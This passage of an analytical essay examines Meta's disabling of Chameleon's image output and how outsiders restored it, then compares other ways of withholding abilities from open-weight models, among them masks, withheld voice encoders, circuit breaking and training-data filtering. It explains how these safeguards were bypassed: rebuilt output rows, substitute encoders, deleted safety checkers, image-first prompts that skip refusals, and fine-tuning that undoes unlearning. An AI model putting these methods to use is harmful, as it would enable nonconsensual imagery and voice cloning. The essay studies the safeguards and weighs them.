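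Janus also shows that a laboratory could get image output cheaply without Meta. Wu and colleagues trained it for seven days on 128 A100 processors, about 21,500 processor-hours. That would cost about $39,000 at the cloud price of $1.80 an hour that Kapoor and colleagues quote for February 2024. This excludes salaries, failed runs and the small language model that DeepSeek started from. Even so, by the autumn of 2024 a laboratory with a modest budget could train a better image generator than the one Meta had withheld.

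### The harms at issue

The evidence that open image generators cause harm is strongest for sexual images of real people. Kapoor and colleagues call the marginal risk here considerable. People had long altered photographs with Photoshop, and users of a Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 sexualized images of women before open diffusion models existed. Open models made the problem worse because a user can fine-tune one on pictures of a particular person. Once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, people with no technical skill can use it, often on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents with real victims.

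This finding seems to favor Meta, but it concerns open image generators as a group, and there were already many of them in June 2024. Kapoor and colleagues think stopping the spread of these models generally isn't feasible because they take so little computing power to run. Someone who wanted to make such an image could choose between a small, fast model with many ready-made variants and a restored Chameleon, which was larger, slower and worse at following prompts. Although the harm is severe, one more weak generator adds very little to it.

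Kapoor and colleagues warn that generated child sexual abuse material could overwhelm the police units that investigate it. That danger grows with the number of images, and a slow generator contributes few. Some people would reject any comparison with existing tools and hold that no company should publish another one capable of producing this material. That is a view about the company's responsibility, which marginal risk doesn't measure.

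Chameleon could in principle write a false news story and illustrate it in one answer, but anyone with a short script could already do the same by passing a language model's text to SDXL. Better open models released later had no obvious protection either. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that Janus-Pro-7B, the successor to Janus, didn't refuse to make fake news pictures, such as one of Donald Trump in prison.

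All of this is inferred from what the models could do, since nobody has measured how much harm any Chameleon model caused. The inference is fairly safe for the first two harms, because existing tools were better for those purposes.

### What image benchmarks may miss

GenEval and FID evaluate how well a model generates ordinary pictures, so a model could score poorly on both and still be unusually good at generating harmful ones. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The researchers compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five models, including Janus and Janus-Pro, that both read and generate images, as Chameleon does. They gave each model 1,184 prompts likely to produce sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise disturbing pictures, made ten images per prompt with external filters switched off, and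 used an automatic classifier to label the images.

The unified models produced more unsafe images than the two diffusion models on every set of prompts. On the set with long, detailed descriptions, an average of 61 percent of Janus-Pro's images were unsafe, against 28 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. When the same prompts were in Chinese, the diffusion models produced no unsafe images because they couldn't interpret the text.

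Leng and colleagues suspected that the diffusion models looked safer partly because they failed more often. They took 50 prompts from the internet forum 4chan and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large returned garbled pictures for 80 percent of the unsafe prompts and 75.5 percent of the harmless ones. No unified model did so for more than 5.5 percent of either set. The classifier labeled almost all the garbled pictures safe. On this explanation, unified models are more dangerous because they understand complicated requests, even if their safety training is no weaker.

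An earlier test found a much smaller difference. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* used 671 prompts from I2P, a standard collection of risky image requests, and found that 43.7 percent produced unsafe results with Janus-Pro-7B and 39.9 percent with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Stable Diffusion did slightly worse on hate, harassment, shocking images and self-harm. The size of the gap evidently depends on how hard the prompts are to understand.

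Neither study included Chameleon. If good comprehension is what makes a unified model risky, it probably added less risk to the restored Chameleon than to Janus-Pro. In GAIR's own experiments, the restored model left out pedestrians and guitars that simple prompts had asked for.

A weak generator could more plausibly add to the risk by producing images that are hard to detect. Leng and colleagues ran images from harmless prompts through four programs that try to recognize AI-generated pictures, and found the unified models' output harder to recognize. Retraining the detectors helped, but a detector trained on one unified model's images did poorly on another's. Pictures from an unfamiliar type of generator may therefore pass as real for a time, whatever their quality. An image-generating Chameleon would have been unfamiliar to detectors in June 2024, but whether they would have missed its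 pictures is unknown.

### Safety tests and documented misuse

There appears to be no published safety test of images from Anole or any other restored Chameleon. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Chameleon on four kinds of question about pictures and on harmful text requests. It marked Chameleon's image generation as unavailable, although anyone had been able to download Anole since July 2024. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that unsafe requests for images succeeded 64 percent of the time with Janus-Pro and 26 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5, but its results include neither Chameleon nor Anole.

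The papers on Anole, Lumina-mGPT and X-Prompt describe no misuse, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, since research papers rarely report it. Cases could exist in news or police records. Victims of a fake image usually can't tell which model produced it, and, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, developers of open models don't see what people generate on their own computers. The lack of documented cases could mean that hardly anyone misused the restored models, or that a few people did and nobody traced it.

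### How much harm the delay could have prevented

A simple calculation separates the arguments about Meta's decision. Let $h$ be the extra harm per day that an official Chameleon with image output would have caused, and $r$ the extra harm per day from the restored models. For about the first 20 days no restored model was available. Over $D$ days, withholding therefore prevented harm of

$$20h + (D-20)(h-r)$$

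If the restored models were as harmful as an official one would have been, $r = h$ and only the first term remains. Over a year, Meta then prevented 20 days of harm out of 365, or about 5 percent. If the restored models were half as harmful, Meta prevented about 53 percent. If they were more than 6 percent more harmful, Meta caused more harm than it prevented. Nobody knows $h$ or $r$, but both must have shrunk after Emu3 and Janus came out, because people who wanted a model of this kind no longer needed Chameleon.

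The case for Meta rests largely on reasons to think that $r$ was well below $h$. Someone had to find the abnormal output rows, write training code and pay for the computing. GAIR's final run would have cost only about $7 at the cloud price above, but the skill required was a real obstacle until July 2024, when GAIR published finished weights and its code. After that, a user only had to download Anole and run unfamiliar software.

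Meta's refusal to support image output kept some of that friction in place. Hugging Face's standard library never added the feature, and leloy's converted copy of Anole had far fewer downloads than Meta's text-only model. An official version would probably have reached many more people. For sexual images of real people, the typical offender is an individual without special skills, so inconvenience should matter. But that person could get an easier and better tool for free, so inconvenience with Chameleon would mostly send them elsewhere.

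Defenders of the decision can also point to the license, which banned anyone from enabling disabled functions. A developer who publishes a general image model usually has to show that a modified version is harmful before demanding its removal, but Meta could have objected to any restored Chameleon at once. Kapoor and colleagues consider action against models tailored for sexual abuse feasible and warranted, and the ban would have made such action simpler. However, Meta left at least some restored models online, and removing them wouldn't have deleted copies already on people's computers. The ban may have deterred some researchers from publishing a restored model, but it didn't deter GAIR.

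Withholding image output also gave Meta some protection from blame. If someone had used a restored Chameleon to make an abusive image, Meta could have answered that it had disabled the function and forbidden anyone to turn it back on. That protection has some value because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. But it doesn't change what people can generate with the model.

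The best argument for caution is that a developer can release an ability later but can't take it back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what developers do before a release for this reason. Meta had left open a later release of image generation, and if nobody had restored the function, it could have studied the risks and then decided. But it had irreversibly published the layers that could generate images. To keep the choice open, Meta would have had to withhold those layers or remove the ability from them.

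### Safeguards that an official release could have carried

Critics of Meta's decision have the best reason to think that $r$ exceeded $h$: GAIR published image output without any safety work, as its paper openly warned, while Meta could have added some. One available model was the checker that came with Stable Diffusion. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), a study of how successive versions of Stable Diffusion changed, describes it as a separate program that looks at a finished picture and acts independently of the generator. CLIP, a network that represents images and text as vectors, turns the picture into a vector $v$. The checker compares it with vectors $c_i$ for forbidden concepts:

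$$\cos(v, c_i) = \frac{v\cdot c_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert}$$

When a score is too high, the software treats the picture as unsafe and blocks it.

Anyone who runs the software can delete this step, and Kapoor and colleagues say that users can easily get around safeguards on open image models in general. Noise in the output rows was a much stronger obstacle, at least for three weeks. But the two measures affect different people. A checker stops people who use a model unmodified, including those who would otherwise get an abusive picture by accident. Meta's noise stopped everyone until July 2024, but after that it did not stop anyone who had downloaded Anole, which has no checker.

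Meta could also have relied on refusals. Peng and colleagues found that Emu3, Janus-Pro and the other open models they tested never explicitly refused an unsafe request for an image. They attribute this to the systems' design, which leaves no way to refuse once the user asks for image generation. Chameleon can choose between text and an image at the start of its answer, so Meta could have trained it to decline in words. The released model explicitly refused 83 percent of the harmful requests in five tasks and gave an unsafe answer to fewer than 1 percent, though it was also the least useful model in the comparison.

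Anole presumably inherited much of this habit. A user can bypass it by forcing the answer to begin with an image, and could have done the same with an official release. So Meta's safeguards would have protected ordinary users but hardly slowed a determined one. Whether that protection would have outweighed the risk from an official model's larger audience is a matter of judgment.

### The loss to research

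Withholding image output also worked against Meta's hope that researchers would use the release to study detection and mitigation. Researchers had no official image-generating version in which to test how often the model produced violent pictures or whether its images fooled detectors.

Anole partly filled the gap, and GAIR built its own research on it. Research on making such models safer mainly used Janus-Pro instead. *EAR* (2025) describes a way to make Janus-Pro-7B forget a concept such as nudity by retraining the first five layers of its transformer for 50 steps. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) uses a unified model's own ability to judge images to separate safe examples from harmful ones, and reports fewer harmful images from both sizes of Janus-Pro across seven categories. Janus-Pro was newer and much better at generating images,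 so researchers might have preferred it even if Meta had released everything. Still, Meta's license made no exception for safety research, which gave cautious laboratories a reason to avoid Anole.

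## Other ways to keep an ability out of open weights, 2025 and 2026

Meta disabled Chameleon's image output by damaging a small part of the output head, and GAIR repaired it with fewer than 6,000 pictures. Other ways to keep an ability out of an open model differ mainly in how much of the ability stays in the published files, which determines how much others must supply to restore it.

### Masks and damaged weights

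The weakest design leaves the weights alone and blocks the ability in the software that runs them, as llama.cpp does by masking Chameleon's image tokens. The mask made little difference with Meta's own weights, but with Anole's working image-token rows, a mask like this would be the only thing stopping the model from producing image tokens. A user could remove it by changing a line or so of code, but would still need the image decoder to see the picture.

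Meta put the obstacle in the weights instead, so GAIR had to train new output rows, which took four processor-hours.

### Kyutai's missing voice encoder

A developer can also leave a whole component out of the download. Several companies have done this with voice cloning, in which a text-to-speech model imitates a person's voice from a few seconds of audio. The French AI laboratory Kyutai published its text-to-speech model in July 2025 but did not release voice cloning directly, "to prevent abuse" (Kyutai, 2025).

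Kyutai TTS 1.6B, a text-to-speech model, works somewhat like Chameleon. A transformer predicts audio tokens, and a separate network called Mimi turns them into sound. A third network converts a 10-second recording of a voice into an embedding, a block of numbers that describes how the speaker sounds. The transformer uses this embedding to generate speech in that voice. Kyutai withheld the third network so that people's voices would be cloned only with their consent. It instead released embeddings for hundreds of voices from public datasets and let users donate their own voices.

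The published transformer can therefore still imitate a voice if it has that voice's embedding, but users have no official way to compute new embeddings. Kyutai preferred this restriction to a watermark, an inaudible mark that identifies generated speech. Its researchers point out that users of an open model can easily switch off a watermark, as they can a mask. They also found that encoding and decoding the audio with Mimi removed every watermark that existing text-to-speech systems used.

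A Hugging Face user, jspaulsen, in *Unmute Encoder*, published a replacement for the missing network. It starts with Mimi's own encoder, which Kyutai had released, and keeps it frozen. A small trainable network on top converts Mimi's output into an embedding of 512 by 125 numbers. For a recording with the official embedding $e$ and the predicted embedding $\hat e$, the loss combines two terms, which in general form are

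$$L = \text{mean}\,|\hat e - e| + \lambda\,\bigl(1 - \cos(\hat e, e)\bigr)$$

The first term compares the embeddings number by number, and the second compares their direction. The weight $\lambda$ stands for the balance jspaulsen chose between them, which the model card doesn't give.

Kyutai published each voice with an embedding made by the withheld network, and the recordings came from public datasets, so an outsider could train a copy on matching pairs of recordings and embeddings. According to jspaulsen's figures, training took 500 steps and went through the data about 83 times, or about six steps per pass, which fits a dataset of only a few hundred voices. This did not require repeating Kyutai's training of the transformer, which took 750,000 steps on a collection of 2.5 million hours of audio.

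The copy's quality is unknown. The card reports a "best metric" of 0.179 without explaining it, and jspaulsen describes no listening test. The network trained on so few voices, for so many passes, that it may reproduce their embeddings but do worse with an unfamiliar speaker. The copy shows that someone could build a replacement with few resources, but it's weak evidence that Kyutai's restriction failed.

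### MegaTTS 3 and Voxtral

The evidence is somewhat better for MegaTTS 3, which the Chinese company ByteDance released on March 22, 2025, according to its PyPI page, *MegaTTS 3*. Voice cloning was a central ability of the model. In the paper *MegaTTS 3*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested it on speakers it hadn't trained on and reported that it matched or beat the strongest competing systems in similarity to the original voices.

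MegaTTS 3 uses a network called WaveVAE to compress a recording into a set of numbers, known as latents, and to turn latents back into sound. ByteDance left the encoder, the half that does the compressing, out of the download "for security issues" and published latents for selected voices. Academic researchers who needed another voice could submit clips of up to 24 seconds to a queue, and ByteDance would check them and return latents for those it approved. Meta offered researchers no similar way to use Chameleon's image generation.

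In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a public discussion on Hugging Face, twpc argued that withholding the encoder kept researchers from studying the whole system and finding its weaknesses. An outsider called ACoderPassBy then made a substitute encoder. drbaph packaged the model with a full WaveVAE in a 4.39-gigabyte download, apparently around July 2025, about four months after ByteDance's release. The package can clone a voice from a sample of 3 to 24 seconds, according to its model card, *MegaTTS3-WaveVAE*, and it comes with a one-click installer for Windows.

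By September 2025, users of a public web demo, *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, could upload a recording and hear a clone of the speaker's voice read new text. The demo's developer credits ACoderPassBy's encoder and calls the result "by no means the best voice cloning solution," though good enough for some uses. Nobody involved published a similarity score for the restored version, so it's unclear how close it comes to ByteDance's original.

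ACoderPassBy's training data and cost don't appear in the demo or the package, but there are two plausible ways to train such an encoder. ByteDance's users needed a sound file and a matching latent file for each voice, so the published voices again supplied pairs to learn from. The download also had to include the WaveVAE decoder, because the model can't produce sound without it. Anyone with a decoder $D$ can train a new encoder $E$ on ordinary recordings $x$, with no latents from ByteDance at all, by minimizing

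$$\lVert D(E(x)) - x \rVert$$

Training changes only the encoder $E$, until the fixed decoder can rebuild each recording from $E$'s output. Speech recordings are plentiful, so a missing encoder is a weak obstacle when the matching decoder is public.

The French company Mistral AI left out the same kind of component, an encoder, in 2026. Its open Voxtral model has 20 preset voices, and Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* directs users who want other voices to the company's own platform. According to vLLM's *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a user who supplies a recording gets an error because the encoder weights aren't available. Deleting the check that produces the error wouldn't help, because there are no weights to load. Mistral gives no safety reason for the omission and may have made it for commercial reasons. According to a summary on daily.dev, one developer worked around it without training an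 encoder, by searching for the audio codes that reproduce an 8-second clip. The search reportedly took about an hour on an Apple computer and gave approximate cloning.

### Kyutai's later releases with cloning

Kyutai has since published voice cloning in other models, including a smaller English model that continues from a sample of the speaker's voice. It scores 74.9 percent on speaker similarity, against 80.9 percent for the main model. Kyutai reasoned that this score was in line with systems already available and that the model therefore "seems safe to open source." Meta could have made a similar marginal-risk argument, supported by a measurement, for Chameleon's images.

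In January 2026 Kyutai released Pocket TTS, a 100-million-parameter model that runs in real time on an ordinary processor. Users running it on their own computers can clone a voice from any recording, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*. Voice cloning was already widely available elsewhere. That month the developer Simon Willison cloned his own voice with Qwen3-TTS, another open model, and warned that anyone with a GPU could now do the same.

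Kyutai replaced the technical barrier with a condition of access. According to Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*, users must log in and accept terms that forbid cloning a voice without the speaker's explicit and lawful consent before they can download the model. Anyone can freely download a second version that lacks voice cloning. The software project OpenEnsemble then republished the cloning weights so that its users could install them without going through Kyutai's access page. It kept the ban on cloning without consent, and the model's CC BY 4.0 license allows redistribution. When a license lets others host copies, a developer therefore learns little from an access page about who ends up with the model.

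### Training the ability away

Another option is to keep every component and retrain the model until it can no longer do the unwanted thing. Researchers have tried this approach, called machine unlearning, mostly to remove dangerous knowledge from text models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reviewed this work and used circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods, as a baseline for its own.

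Circuit breaking makes small additions to several of a model's layers and trains them on two sets of examples. On harmless text, the training keeps the model's internal vectors as they were. On text about the unwanted subject, it pushes the vectors toward right angles to their original direction. In the five-token example from the earlier sections, the final vector $(1, 2)$ gave the correct image token A a probability of 80 percent. If training turned that vector into $(2, -1)$, A's probability would fall below 0.1 percent, even with Meta's original output rows.

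If training rotated every image vector in the same way, new output rows could compensate by matching the rotated vectors. Circuit breaking is therefore meant to scramble the vectors so thoroughly that no set of rows can recover the information from them. If Meta had achieved this in Chameleon, GAIR could not have restored image generation by retraining the output head alone.

GAIR could still have retrained the layers. O'Brien and colleagues found that attackers could consistently undo existing defenses of this kind with several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. They cite earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability underneath, so a little more fine-tuning can bring it back. In their own tests, circuit breaking failed quickly even when they fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles.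 A user who adapted such a model for a harmless purpose could restore the ability by accident, without any examples of it.

All of these results concern text, so it's unclear how well such training would remove image generation from a model like Chameleon.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learns something is harder to corrupt than one that learns it and is then made to forget it. As a relatively harmless stand-in for knowledge related to biological weapons, they used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on topics such as virology and genetic engineering.

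They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms. Over 90 percent of the training documents contained too few of them to be flagged and stayed in. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4 percent of the main training data and 9.4 percent of the data for a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to remove from the final stage, which lowered the share removed there to about 5 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

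The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, filtering the data for all but one. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense.

Testing the filtered models' knowledge of biology took more care, because always picking the longest answer in WMDP-Bio gets 46 percent right, against 25 percent for guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

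The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the same 24,453 documents they had used to build the filter. Two passes through the collection took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores stayed low throughout, which means the models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier defenses. Fine-tuning on WikiText, which had undone circuit breaking, didn't restore the knowledge either. The test stopped at 10,000 steps, so it's unknown how much more fine-tuning would have been needed to restore the knowledge.

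O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this a large obstacle in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would take more expertise. The defense therefore works best where the missing knowledge is rare, and a determined group with the right documents might still get past it.

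The filter also fails when an attacker supplies the information, since the filtered models could use a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who already has the right document could read it themselves.

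Filtering also seems to suit some abilities better than others. In earlier studies, removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but much less well for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. They tested only fairly weak text models without instruction training, and they note that someone might find a better attack.

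Image generation resembles neither case very closely. Chameleon learned it from the same billions of pictures from which it learned to read images, so there was no small set of documents to filter out. The nearest equivalent to a filter would have been to leave image tokens out of the training loss. A filter could more easily remove certain subjects, such as nudity, from an image generator's training pictures, which would address particular harms but leave the general ability in place.

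### Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer

Meta's later open models apparently never learned to generate images, so, unlike with Chameleon, Meta had no such ability to withhold. Llama 4, released in April 2025, accepts text and images but returns only text. Meta calls it an early-fusion model, as it did Chameleon, but Llama 4 has a separate vision encoder that turns images into vectors for the language model to read, and Meta has described no codebook of image tokens for it to produce.

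Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, is a clearer case because Hugging Face describes its parts in detail. A 2-billion-parameter vision encoder processes pictures and video, and a 28-billion-parameter text decoder writes the answer. The encoder divides a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merges each group of four into one vector, which it passes to the decoder. Unlike Chameleon's fixed codes, these vectors can take any value, so the output head has no list of possible patches to score and the model can't be trained to predict the next patch as Chameleon was.

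On this evidence, Meta never built image output into either model, so neither is a case of capability withholding. The clause in Llama 4's use policy against enabling disabled functions therefore doesn't indicate that the model has a hidden image generator. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 license has no such clause.

Meta made Muse Glimmer by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model from its Muse family. If a larger Muse model can generate images, a text decoder that learned only from its text would not inherit that ability. Developers could use distillation to release some of a model's abilities and withhold others. O'Brien and colleagues mention a proof of concept in which another group distilled models of up to 500 million parameters on filtered data and found that they resisted up to 500 steps of fine-tuning.

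Anyone who wanted to generate images with Muse Glimmer would have to connect a separate image generator or add image tokens and teach the model to predict them. DeepSeek's Janus gives a rough idea of the work involved, since its developers spent about 21,500 processor-hours turning a small language model into one that reads and generates images.

### The cost of restoration

The table lists the designs in rough order of how much of the ability they leave in the published files.

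| Design | Case | What someone must supply | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking in software | llama.cpp's support for Chameleon | A code change | Minutes, if the weights work |
| Damaging the output layer | Chameleon-7B | Example images and new output rows | 5,859 images, 4 processor-hours |
| Leaving out a component | Kyutai TTS | A new voice encoder | 500 training steps, quality unknown |
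| Leaving out a component | MegaTTS 3 | A new voice encoder | Unpublished; done in about four months |
| Training the ability away | Circuit breaking and similar methods on text models | Further fine-tuning, sometimes on unrelated text | Several hundred steps or fewer |
| Filtering the training data | The 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues | The missing knowledge, as training text or in the prompt | More than 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens by fine-tuning alone |
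| Never training the ability | Muse Glimmer | An image generator, or training to predict images | Perhaps thousands of processor-hours |

The figures aren't directly comparable. Those for Chameleon and Kyutai TTS show how much training one outsider did in a run that succeeded, or that its developer considered worth publishing. The figure for filtering shows how much training its own inventors did without restoring the ability, so restoring it would take more, by an unknown amount. The work per step also differs greatly. Each step in the filtering attack processed up to 33,000 tokens through the whole model, while jspaulsen trained only a small network on top of a frozen one.

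The standard of success also varies. Anole has benchmark scores, but there are only informal remarks about the restored voice models. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to test questions, which can show that a model knows certain facts but not that it could help anyone build a weapon.

The mask in llama.cpp probably wasn't meant as a safeguard. People's incentives also differed with the ability they were trying to restore. Hobbyists and researchers who work on a voice encoder or an image generator publish what they make, while anyone who restored knowledge of biological weapons would have good reason to keep quiet about it.
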